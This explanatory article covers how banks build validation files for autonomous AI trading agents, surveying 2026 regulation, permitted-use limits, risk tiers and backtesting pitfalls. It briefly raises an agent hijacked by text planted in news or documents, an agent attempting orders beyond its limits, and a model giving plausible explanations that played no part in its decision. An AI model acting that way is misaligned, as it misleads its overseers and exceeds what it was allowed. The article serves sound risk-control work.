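# The validation file for an autonomous agent in finance: rationale, testing record, failed variants and independent sign-off

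## What a validation file is and which rules ask for one

A validation file is the set of documents and data on which a financial firm bases its decision to let an AI agent trade, lend or move money. An agent here means a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders, within permissions the firm has given it. The file sets out what the agent is for, how the firm tested it, which versions the developers tried and dropped, and who outside the team that built it approved it to run.

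The idea comes from banking and is much older than AI agents. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, and in 2011 it joined the Federal Reserve in publishing general guidance on model risk. The OCC withdrew both documents in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 17 April, and announced a replacement. The new text is the best source for the vocabulary, although it does not cover agents.

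### Models, model risk and validation

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2) in 2026. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This includes a formula that estimates a borrower's probability of default from income and debts. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a column, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

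Model risk is the potential for financial harm from using models, including harm from decisions based on their output. Some of it comes from faults in the model, such as a bad assumption or poor data. But the Federal Reserve notes that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. For example, a formula that predicts loan defaults well for salaried employees may fail when a bank uses it on farmers.

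Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected, how far one can rely on it and where its limits lie. The agencies divide it into three components. Reviewers examine conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense for the model's purpose. They carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what then happened. Monitoring continues after launch, because products, clients and markets change. Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions for urgent business needs. In those cases, they suggest that the bank tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also look for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

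The most familiar form of outcomes analysis for a trading strategy is the backtest, a simulation of what the strategy would have earned on past data. The developer gives the strategy the prices from a day several years ago, records the trades it would have made, repeats this for each following day, and then adds up the gains and losses.

The usual score for a backtest is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns

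The risk-free rate is what the money would have earned in something like short-term government bills. The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary around their average. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, as does one that beats it by 4% with a standard deviation of 5%. The ratio therefore measures excess return per unit of standard deviation, not the size of the profit. Analysts often calculate it from daily returns and annualize it by multiplying by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year. If returns on different days are uncorrelated, this works because the average return grows in proportion to the number of days, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number.

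### Why an agent is harder to validate

These methods suit a system that produces a number for a person to use, but an agent acts on its own output. If a conventional model estimates a bond's chance of default at 2% when the true figure is 6%, an analyst may notice the error before any money moves. An agent that makes the same error can place an order before anyone checks the estimate.

Outcomes analysis also becomes less useful. A reviewer can compare a forecast of defaults with the defaults that followed, but a purchase has no correct answer to compare it with, and its profit or loss depends a good deal on luck. Today's purchase also changes the holdings from which the agent starts tomorrow, so one mistake can lead to another. Ordinary alarms may miss these mistakes. As a National Law Review article on the OCC's latest framework notes, a system can keep operating normally from a technical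 standpoint while it takes harmful actions.

An agent's decisions can also vary between runs. A language model composes text by picking each next fragment according to probabilities, usually with an element of chance, so two runs on identical prices and holdings can end in different orders. A different result on a rerun would reveal a bug in a default formula, but it is normal for an agent. A single backtest therefore shows only one of the agent's possible results, and a reviewer must establish how widely those results vary and how bad the worst of them are.

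Finally, the firm may not control what it has validated. A bank that rents a language model from a vendor often cannot inspect the model's training data or inner workings, and the vendor can update or withdraw it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) came across a firm that had to redesign its product after the underlying model was retired, according to the National Law Review's summary of the regulator's findings from October 2026. An update that leaves the product running is arguably more awkward for a validator, because the old test results stop applying to the system in use even though nothing breaks.

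Banks have always delegated trading to human traders, who also act, vary from day to day and may leave at short notice. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, stressed in a speech of 11 November 2026 that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that a delegate's aims differ from those of the person who delegates. The comparison with agents is useful up to a point. Banks manage traders through limits and supervision, which carry over to agents fairly well, but also through pay, reputation and the threat of dismissal, which do not. Banks need a replacement for that second group of controls, and evidence from testing is the obvious candidate.

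The OCC still considers some principles of model risk management instructive, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how fast the system changes and how much its outputs vary. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when outputs vary or when updates, prompts or third parties alter a system's behaviour. In practice, this probably means more runs per test and more frequent retesting.

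### How many firms use agents

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services on 26 October 2026. Legal 500 reports that 86% of the 196 respondents said they used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The respondent population and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, so the eleven-point gap is not a reliable measure of growth.

The figures on agents come from a smaller group, the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans then made and executed. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The results describe the participating firms, not the sector, and two firms are too few to estimate how common autonomous agents are. The results do suggest that when firms say they use agents, they usually mean something much less autonomous than a system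 that trades by itself.

The findings on vendors bear more directly on validation. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Firms also reported controls on data risk before deployment more often than monitoring and review afterwards, which is a concern if the vendor can change the system after launch.

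### An example agent and its file

In an invented example, the asset-management desk of a large bank wants a language-model agent to manage a $50 million portfolio of exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade on an exchange like a single share. Once a day the agent rebalances the portfolio by deciding how to shift money between the funds and sending the orders. No order may exceed $1 million (2% of the portfolio). An outside vendor owns the language model and runs it on its own servers.

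The desk tried 200 variants before arriving at this agent. A variant is any version of the agent or its strategy that the developers evaluated, whether they kept it or dropped it. Variants might differ in their prompt (the written instructions to the language model) or in the length of the price history they work from. The desk used 1,250 trading days of past data, about five years. The best variant had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.6, and the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the variants was 0.5.

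If the portfolio's returns had a standard deviation of 10% a year, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6 would mean beating the risk-free rate by 16 percentage points a year. The equivalent daily ratio is 1.6 divided by the square root of 252, or about 0.1, so the average day's gain over the risk-free rate is only a tenth of the daily standard deviation. It takes many days of returns to distinguish an edge that small from noise, and the desk chose this variant because it had the best result of 200.

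The desk's validation file would open with the agent's purpose, the reasons for its design and its permitted use, meaning the tasks, data, tools and amounts for which the desk seeks approval. Next come the backtests and separate tests of the agent's behaviour, such as how it responds when a price is missing or when a document contains text written to hijack it. A register lists all 200 variants with their settings and results. A configuration record gives the exact model version, prompts, tools, data, settings and permissions that the desk tested, because results for one configuration may not hold for another. The file also contains the report and decision of the independent reviewer, a person or team that neither built the agent nor profits from its launch. If senior management deploys the agent despite the reviewer's refusal, the file records the override and the reasons for it. The file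 closes with the conditions that would end the approval.

### Which rules apply as of December 2026

The rules on this subject are mostly recent, and most are less binding than a newcomer to bank regulation might expect. In SR 26-2, for example, the agencies state that the document sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller ones whose models are unusually prevalent or complex.

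In another footnote, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because they considered both novel and rapidly evolving. For these systems, they refer each bank to its own risk management and governance practices. The OCC added that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

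The example agent therefore falls outside SR 26-2, but parts of it may be covered. Suppose the agent consults a conventional statistical forecast of how much each fund's price will fluctuate. That forecast is a traditional quantitative model, so the agencies' principles apply to it. On this reading, the bank would have supervisory guidance for the forecast but not for the system that trades on it.

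The OCC moved to fill the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to ordinary AI. Under Executive Order 14434 the US government now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, along with their expected capabilities. The framework itself, published as OCC (2026), has sixteen components, from purpose and permitted use through testing to independent challenge, and it explicitly covers market activities. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance deals with the others. (It also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.)

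The OCC's framework is for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists the institutions it covers: national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. The framework creates no new obligations for them. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and highlights its permissive wording, such as what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

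Banks would still be mistaken to ignore the framework. Jones Day expects that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show how they approve, test, monitor and control consequential AI applications. Its list of relevant materials includes risk assessments, limits on autonomous actions, validation results and override procedures, which together make up most of a validation file. Steptoe also mentions a September 2026 framework from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors that gives state examiners their own risk-based approach.

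The UK's FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement on 19 October 2026. The National Law Review explains that the regulator proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones to their use of AI. The examples have no legal force of their own, but they rest on requirements that do, including the Consumer Duty, which makes firms responsible for the outcomes their customers get. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. Others had gaps in their documentation because they lacked a formal process to test, challenge and approve AI uses. The Prudential Regulation Authority also has a supervisory statement on model risk management for banks, SS1/23.

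The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has gone further towards applying ordinary model rules to agents. RBI (2026) announced a draft in June that applied to all models used by the firms it regulates, including third-party and AI models. The final text followed on 3 December. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the RBI replaced a proposed standard framework with a policy that each firm's board approves, described the result as "in the nature of Guidance" and set no timeline for implementation. The RBI left out uniform standards for validation and documentation, although some respondents had asked for them.

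*RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) describes additional requirements for AI that can generate content, use tools and data independently, or initiate and execute actions. They include human oversight, verification of outputs and measures to deal with variation between outputs. Where a firm cannot see inside a vendor's model, it may validate by other means, such as backtests, comparison with benchmarks set in advance and checks on the stability of outputs. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that firms should arrange independent validation even when the provider has supplied its own. A bank under this guidance would struggle to justify having no validation file for an agent like the example.

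The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. The duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. The blog essay *Two Regulators Blinked. The Agent Fleet Did Not* reports that a political agreement to defer them from August 2026 to December 2027 was reached on 7 May 2026, and the National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the change had become law. The credit-scoring duties would apply to an agent that decides on consumer loans, but not to one that rebalances a portfolio of funds. The EU's separate rules on algorithmic trading are more relevant to a trading agent at an EU investment firm. Canada's federal banking supervisor has a guideline on model risk management, E-23.

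| Rule | Date | Addressed to | Force | Position on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve with the OCC and FDIC | 17 April 2026 | US banks, chiefly those above $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable; supervisors may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law | Excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Bulletin 2026-54, OCC | 4 November 2026 | OCC examiners | No new requirements for banks; examiners may use it | Mainly about generative and agentic AI |
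| FCA practice examples | 19 October 2026 | UK regulated firms | No new rules; existing rules bind | Cover AI use in general |
| RBI guidance on model risk | 3 December 2026 | Indian banks, non-bank lenders, credit information companies and others | Guidance with no implementation timeline | Adds safeguards for AI that can act |
| EU AI Act, duties on credit scoring | From December 2027 | Firms that provide or use AI to score individuals' credit | Binding law, duties not yet in application | Depends on the use, so a lending agent may fall within it |

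If the bank in the example is a US national bank, neither SR 26-2 nor the November framework obliges it to compile a validation file for its agent, but it has practical reasons to do so. An examiner may ask how the desk approved the agent, and if the agent loses money through weak controls, the bank's supervisor can still treat the weakness as an unsafe practice. The desk also benefits from knowing whether a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 is meaningful before it hands the agent $50 million.

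## Stating the purpose, the limits and the reasons for the design

To judge whether a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 is good enough, a reviewer needs to know what the agent is for and what it would replace. The desk explains both in the rationale, the first part of the file. For conventional models, the Federal Reserve also recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose, because it helps developers choose their data, methods and tests.

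### The business need and the alternatives

A statement of need should contain a quantity. "Use AI to improve portfolio performance" is a poor one because almost any result would satisfy it. Suppose a portfolio manager at the example bank now rebalances the portfolio to fixed target weights once a month, and the agent's model fees, data, monitoring and validation would cost $200,000 a year. On a $50 million portfolio, that is 0.4 percentage points of annual return. To justify its cost, the agent must earn at least that much more than monthly rebalancing does, after trading costs and without extra risk.

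One alternative is to use no agent. Another is a simple rule, such as software that trades a fund back to its target weight whenever its weight drifts more than two percentage points away. The rule costs little to run and gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it. The desk could also let the language model recommend trades and leave the orders to the manager. For each alternative it rejects, the desk should record the reason and the evidence for it.

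### Permitted use in terms that a reviewer can test

The OCC suggests that a bank may document an agent's boundaries before deployment and again after a material change. According to Morrison Foerster, the boundaries cover what the agent is and is not for, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person may need to review or suspend it. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's advice to state them "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description".

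"The agent will trade prudently in liquid funds" is too vague, since two reviewers could disagree about whether a given order complies. A short program can check every order against a more precise version: "The agent may buy and sell the 12 funds on the attached list, in orders of no more than $1 million." Precise wording also tends to expose gaps. The $1 million limit does not stop the agent from buying $20 million of one fund in twenty orders, so the desk also needs a limit on the daily total, say $5 million or 10% of the portfolio.

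The desk also has to enforce the limits. An instruction in the prompt only makes a breach less likely, so separate software should check each order and block any that breaks a limit. The desk should log blocked orders, since they are evidence of how the agent behaves.

Within these limits, the OCC suggests separating what a system may do alone from what calls for "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". The example agent could send ordinary orders by itself but would need the manager's approval to trade more than $5 million in a day. It would abstain from trading a fund whose price is missing and alert the manager if two price sources disagree.

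According to Mayer Brown, the OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose the agent buys a thirteenth fund, which then rises 3%. The profit from one trade is mostly luck, but the purchase shows that a control did not work, and nobody had tested the agent on that fund. A bank that excused profitable breaches would learn about its weak controls only from losses. As a compromise in contracts for higher-risk uses, Mayer Brown suggests that the parties may limit legal remedies to material breaches but still require the AI provider to report unauthorized actions.

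The OCC also expects purposes to change. It notes that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". This would apply if the desk had first used the language model to write market summaries and later connected it to the order system. Even if the model were identical, its approval for writing summaries would not show that it can trade.

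### The OCC's four risk tiers

How much evidence the desk needs depends on what could go wrong. The OCC suggests classifying uses by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

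The OCC illustrates this with four tiers. Jones Day describes Tier 4 as the lowest risk, with no exposed customer or financial data and a human in control. Tier 1 systems have significant autonomy and may affect customers or finances. The OCC's examples, quoted in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 (Critical) and both AI-assisted underwriting and agent-initiated customer messages in Tier 2 (High).

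The example agent probably belongs in Tier 1, because it moves money without asking for approval. The desk could argue that it belongs in Tier 2 because $50 million is small for a large bank and the desk can reverse most trades at a modest cost. No formula settles the question. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC neither requires scoring nor assigns fixed controls to each tier. Two banks could therefore agree on the tier and still apply quite different controls, so the desk's reasons are more informative than the tier label.

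On this approach, replacing the language model with the simple drift rule would not necessarily lower the tier, because the rule would also send orders by itself, although it would be much easier to validate. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, counts complexity as a source of risk in conventional models, along with the number of assumptions and how critical they are. Both views are reasonable, since a bad order does the same harm whatever produced it, but a complex system has more ways to produce one.

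### The Mills Review's five levels of autonomy

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board of how AI could change retail financial services, has a finer scale for the autonomy part of the classification. Mills credits the scale to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) and defines each level by the role left to the human. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the example desk.

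| Level | Human role | Mills's retail example | On the example desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | AI summarises product terms on request | AI summarises a fund's prospectus |
| L2 | Collaborator | AI compares savings products with the user's input | Manager and AI work out an allocation together |
| L3 | Consultant | AI builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | AI drafts an allocation and asks the manager for guidance |
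| L4 | Approver | AI prepares a transfer for approval | AI prepares the day's orders and the manager signs them off |
| L5 | Observer | AI executes approved actions and logs them for review | AI sends the orders and the manager monitors them |

The example agent works at L5 for ordinary orders and at L4 on days when its planned trades total more than $5 million. Mills sees deeper risks around consent, accountability, auditability and redress at L5, because people set the parameters in advance and no longer make each decision. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) warns that firms with mainly wholesale business should not assume that the review's findings apply to them, but the scale's terms are still useful for a trading desk.

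The OCC distinguishes approval before an action ("human-in-the-loop") from active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene ("human-on-the-loop"). These correspond roughly to L4 and L5. Greenberg Traurig notes that monitoring loses its value if it leaves too little time to step in. If the example agent sent its orders within a second of deciding, the manager would see them too late to stop them. To prevent this, the desk could have the agent post its orders 15 minutes before sending them.

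The desk also has to explain why it wants L5. The agent acts only once a day, so a manager could approve every batch of orders in a few minutes, and saving those minutes is a weak reason to give up the approval. A better reason is that a person who approves similar orders every morning may soon stop reading them. Mills acknowledges that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or rely too readily on a model's output. But Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that even for the FCA's own AI, he recommends the consultant and approver levels and not the observer level (L5). The desk would do well to start at L4 and use the record of approvals and refusals to support a later request for L5.

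### Assumptions and known limitations

Each assumption in the file should come with an observation that would show it to be false. For example, the desk assumes that an order of $1 million does not noticeably move a fund's price, and it can check this by comparing the prices it gets with those quoted just before. It also assumes that the vendor still serves the model version the desk tested. It can check the version identifier every day and rerun a fixed set of questions, although answers that vary from run to run make small changes hard to detect.

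A known limitation should lead to a restriction or at least a warning. If the 1,250 days of past data run from 2021 to 2025, they contain only one calendar year, 2022, in which US shares and bonds both fell heavily. The desk therefore knows little about how the agent behaves when holding both doesn't give the usual protection. The desk could require the manager's approval for all orders once shares and bonds have both fallen by a stated amount over a month.

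### Conceptual soundness when nobody can inspect the model

The example desk cannot use the theory behind the language model to show that its agent is conceptually sound, because the vendor does not disclose that theory. For conventional models that are hard to assess on theoretical grounds, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models. Its guidance excludes generative AI, but the suggestion is still useful here. The desk has to show why an agent built this way should allocate money better than something simpler, but it does not have to explain how the model composes a sentence.

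Suppose the drift rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over the same five years, against the agent's 1.6. Both portfolios hold the same funds, so their good and bad days partly cancel out in the comparison. If the returns on different days are independent, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random error) is roughly:

standard error of the gap ≈ √(2 × (1 − correlation) ÷ number of years)

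With a correlation of 0.8 between the two portfolios' returns, the standard error is 0.28, so the gap of 0.4 is about 1.4 standard errors. An agent with no real advantage would do at least this well about 8% of the time. The chance is higher for this agent, because the desk picked it as the best of 200 variants.

The same formula shows that the desk can prove little about its business need. If returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, the 0.4 percentage points that would pay for the agent add only 0.04 to the Sharpe ratio. The desk would need about 1,000 years of data for a gap that small to reach two standard errors. Five years of data can support a claim that the agent has a large advantage, but the desk must still rely on judgment to say that the agent covers its costs.

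Ablation, removing one component at a time and testing again, helps show where an advantage comes from. The desk might remove the news summaries, shorten the price history or replace the language model with random choices under the same limits. If random choices do almost as well, most of the return comes from the list of funds. If the agent does equally well without the news, the desk should probably remove it, since an outsider could try to hijack the agent through news text. Ablation can mislead when components overlap. Removing either the news or the price history may change little because each makes up for the loss of the other, so the desk should also try removing both. The desk should record each of these versions in the register as a variant.

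Interpretability methods try to trace an output to its causes. Many of them require access to the numbers inside the model, which the desk lacks, but the desk can change an input and observe the output. It might reverse a headline about rising inflation and run the agent 50 times on each version. If the bond holdings hardly differ, the headline probably has little influence on them, at least under those test conditions.

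The desk can also ask the agent to explain its trades, but this is weaker evidence, because the explanation is also generated text and a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. If the agent says it sold bonds because of inflation and still sells them after the desk reverses the headline, the explanation is doubtful. Unreliable explanations are a more serious problem for an agent that lends, because a US lender may have to tell a rejected applicant why in an "adverse action notice". Legal 500 reports that the OCC's tiering method considers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that is sufficient for such duties.

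### Could the desk have written the rationale afterwards?

A reviewer may reasonably suspect that the desk tried 200 variants, picked the best one and then came up with a reason for its success. A language model can now produce a convincing economic story for almost any pattern of trades in seconds. An explanation found after the result may still be true, but a reader cannot tell from its quality whether it is true or invented.

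The remedy is to record the reasoning before the test. An entry dated 12 January might predict that the agent will gain mainly by cutting its bond holdings when inflation news worsens, and that it will lose most of its advantage without the news summaries. An ablation test, which reruns the agent without the summaries, can then show whether that prediction was wrong. The reviewer should hold a copy of the entry or its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Entries need consecutive numbers, or the desk could write ten contradictory predictions and show only the successful one. If the desk changes its mind, it adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

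The OCC's suggested timing, "before deployment", is looser than this. A bank could meet it by documenting the agent's purpose the day before launch, after seeing every test result.

Dated entries cannot reveal a test that the desk ran in secret. They also don't rule out hindsight. A developer writing in January 2026 already knows that inflation hurt bonds in 2022, so a prediction written before the backtest may still draw on that knowledge. Only data that arrives after the entry avoids this problem. The desk could run the agent for three months without sending its orders, but the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio over that period is about 2, so the result would give little evidence about skill. The trial is more useful for checking whether the agent trades for the predicted reasons.

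### Why pass marks come before results

The same reasoning applies to pass marks. Suppose 80% of agents with real skill would reach a certain mark, and 5% of agents without skill would reach it by luck. A pass then multiplies the odds that the agent has skill by 80 ÷ 5, or 16. If the desk instead lowers the mark until its agent passes, any agent will pass, skilled or not. The factor is then 100 ÷ 100, or 1, and the pass provides no information about skill.

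People rarely move a pass mark openly, since it is easier to choose the measure after seeing the results. If the desk can pick from five independent measures, and a worthless agent has a 5% chance of passing each one, the agent's chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The desk should therefore fix the measure, the data and the number of runs when it sets the pass mark. The reviewer should agree to all four then, because the desk has an interest in a low mark.

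### A specimen purpose statement

The following statement for the example agent puts these items together.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 1, 12 January 2026, before the first backtest. Version 2, 1 December 2026, adds only the classification. The independent reviewer holds copies of both. |
| Business need | Earn at least 0.4 percentage points a year more than monthly rebalancing, after trading costs and without a higher standard deviation of returns. |
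| Task | Once each trading day, divide a $50 million portfolio among 12 listed exchange-traded funds and send the orders. |
| Outside the purpose | Borrowing, selling funds the portfolio does not hold, trading any other product, contacting customers, changing its own prompt or permissions. |
| Access | Only the desk's scheduling program may start the agent. It may use daily prices, news summaries from one named supplier and the order system. |
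| May do alone | Send orders of up to $1 million each and $5 million a day in total, 15 minutes after posting them to the manager. |
| Needs approval | Any day's orders above $5 million in total. All orders after shares and bonds have both fallen by more than 5% in a month. |
| Must abstain or escalate | Do not trade a fund whose price is missing. Alert the manager if two price sources differ by more than 1%. |
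| Main assumptions | Orders of this size do not noticeably move prices. The vendor serves the tested model version. |
| Known limitations | The test data contains only one year in which shares and bonds both fell heavily. Outputs vary between runs. |
| Alternatives | Monthly rebalancing by the manager, the drift rule, and an agent that only recommends trades. |
| Classification (version 2 only) | OCC Tier 1. Mills level L5 within the limits, L4 where the manager must approve. |
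| Performance mark | A deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 95%, counting every variant. |
| Behaviour mark | Limit breaches in fewer than 1% of runs, shown with 95% confidence over at least 300 runs. |
| If the agent misses a mark | The desk does not deploy it. Any new mark needs a new dated version and fresh test data. |

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the estimated probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds what luck alone would give the best of all the variants tried. Because the calculation accounts for the number of variants, the desk can set the threshold before it knows how many it will try. The 95% threshold is a convention. A bank more worried about approving a worthless agent than about rejecting a good one could reasonably set it higher, provided it did so in January.

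For the behaviour mark, a run is one complete pass through the daily task, from reading the data to sending the orders, and a breach is any attempt to go outside the limits. The number of runs matters because an agent that breaches its limits in 1% of runs would complete 50 runs without a breach about 60% of the time, but 300 runs only about 5% of the time. Even a rate of 1% would mean two or three attempted breaches in a year of daily trading, so the mark is acceptable only if separate software blocks them. The desk should tolerate no breaches that reach the market.

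## Testing decisions on past data

Once the pass marks are fixed, the desk can run the agent on past data. A mistake in any step of a backtest is more likely to improve the agent's results than to worsen them, partly because developers search harder for bugs when results are bad. A reviewer can't find such mistakes from the final Sharpe ratio and has to rerun the steps, so the file must make that possible.

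### One simulated day

After the simulated close on 14 March 2023, for example, the test software gives the agent the prices so far, the news summaries published by then and the holdings left from the previous simulated day. The agent responds with an order to sell $1 million of a bond fund and another to buy $1 million of a share fund. The software checks both orders against the limits, fills them at prices from 15 March, deducts the trading costs and values the portfolio at that day's close. The change in value since the previous close is the day's return. After 1,250 rounds, the desk calculates the Sharpe ratio from the series of returns.

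The software waits until 15 March because nobody knows a closing price until the market has closed. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an order based on a closing price cannot normally be filled at that price. Many studies assume it can, according to *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026). This assumption credits the agent with any overnight price move after its decision, which a real order sent after the close would miss. The backtest should also include the 15 minutes between posting the orders and sending them.

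The agent's decisions are the hardest step to reproduce because they vary between runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* describes the tension between this variation and regulators' demands for audit trails. The desk can avoid much of the problem by storing every raw reply. A reviewer can then run the stored replies through the test software, which should reproduce the returns exactly, and separately rerun the agent to see how much the results vary.

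| Step | What the file must contain |
|---|---|
| Data | The dataset and a hash of it, the time at which each item became available, the list of eligible funds and the date and rule by which the desk chose them |
| Decision | Model version, prompt, settings, tools, and the full input and raw reply for each day of each run |
| Execution | The code that turns replies into orders, the time and source of each fill price, and all blocked or unfilled orders |
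| Costs | The rate for each type of cost, the evidence for it, and the cost level at which the agent's advantage disappears |
| Returns | Daily holdings, trades and returns before and after costs for each run, with the code that calculates the Sharpe ratio |
| Final check | The dates of the data kept back, the frozen configuration, proof of when the desk opened the data, and the result |

Software can collect most of this automatically. TradeArena, a test system described in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), records observations, decisions, orders, fills and portfolio state in every run. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, also logged the code revision, software package versions and data hashes. A changed package can make a rerun fail as easily as a changed prompt can.

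### What trading costs take away

Gencay charged 0.01% of each trade for commission and 0.02% for the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices. He added a charge for market impact that rose with the square root of the order's size relative to normal trading volume. If the example agent traded its full $5 million limit every day and paid only commission and spread, it would pay $1,500 a day, or about $378,000 a year. That is 0.76% of the portfolio, nearly twice the 0.4 percentage points the agent must earn to cover its running costs.

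The assumed trading cost can also change which strategy performs best. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, tested a fixed trading rule on ten large US stocks from January 2023 to June 2024. The rule imitated a cautious language-model trader but used no language model. It gained 147% without costs, 131% at a cost of 0.10% per trade and 108% at 0.25%. Holding the ten stocks gained 120% in all three cases, so the rule did better only at the two lower cost levels.

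Xu and colleagues cite a rerun of TradingAgents, a real language-model system in which several models play roles such as analyst and trader. Over one year and five stocks, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. The published results lack the detail needed to reconstruct those ratios, a problem the desk's file should prevent.

### Leakage through the data

Leakage occurs when a test gives the agent information from after the decision date. Revised data is a common source. Suppose a statistics office first reports growth of 1.2% for a quarter and corrects it to 2.0% a year later. A database that keeps only the latest figure will show the agent 2.0% on a date when investors saw 1.2%. Restated company accounts and corrected news stories cause the same problem. An agent's own notes can also cause leakage if the test lets it read a summary it wrote after a later trade.

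Storing each version of a figure with its release time lets the software give the agent only what was available on the date being tested. Telling the agent in a prompt to ignore the future is a poor substitute. Gencay let the model choose only from inputs that excluded future data. The desk can check its software by altering every price and news item after 14 March 2023 and rebuilding the agent's input for that day. If the input changes, the software is letting later data through.

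Information from the future can also leak into a test through the list of assets. Using today's members of a share index as the list for 2005 leaves out companies that later failed and includes some that joined because they grew. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites older research on mutual funds that estimates the distortion from such omissions at 0.1% to 0.9% of return a year. Xu and colleagues warn that these figures do not apply directly to agents that trade stocks. Still, the upper figure is more than twice what the example agent needs to earn.

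Yao and Zheng's ten stocks, which include Nvidia and Meta, show how much hindsight can improve a test result. Holding all ten had a Sharpe ratio of 3.2 in their test, which nobody choosing stocks in 2020 could have counted on. The example desk has a milder version of this problem if it chose its 12 funds in 2026, because it could not have picked funds that closed before then. It could instead use a rule that relies only on information available in January 2021, such as taking the largest fund in each of 12 categories. Comparing the agent with the drift rule on the same funds also helps, because the choice of funds inflates both results.

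### When the model remembers the test period

Even if every input is dated correctly, the language model's training data can leak later information into a backtest. Suppose the vendor states that the training data ends in June 2025. On a simulated day in January 2022, the agent receives only the news available at that time, but the model's training data probably includes many articles about the inflation and bond losses that followed. About 90% of the desk's five-year backtest falls inside the training period.

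Xu and colleagues cite research showing that models can recall economic and financial data and that telling them to respect a historical date has limited effect. The desk also cannot rule out such recall by quizzing the model. If the model gives a wrong answer about bond returns in 2022, it may still hold information that the question failed to bring out and that influences its trades.

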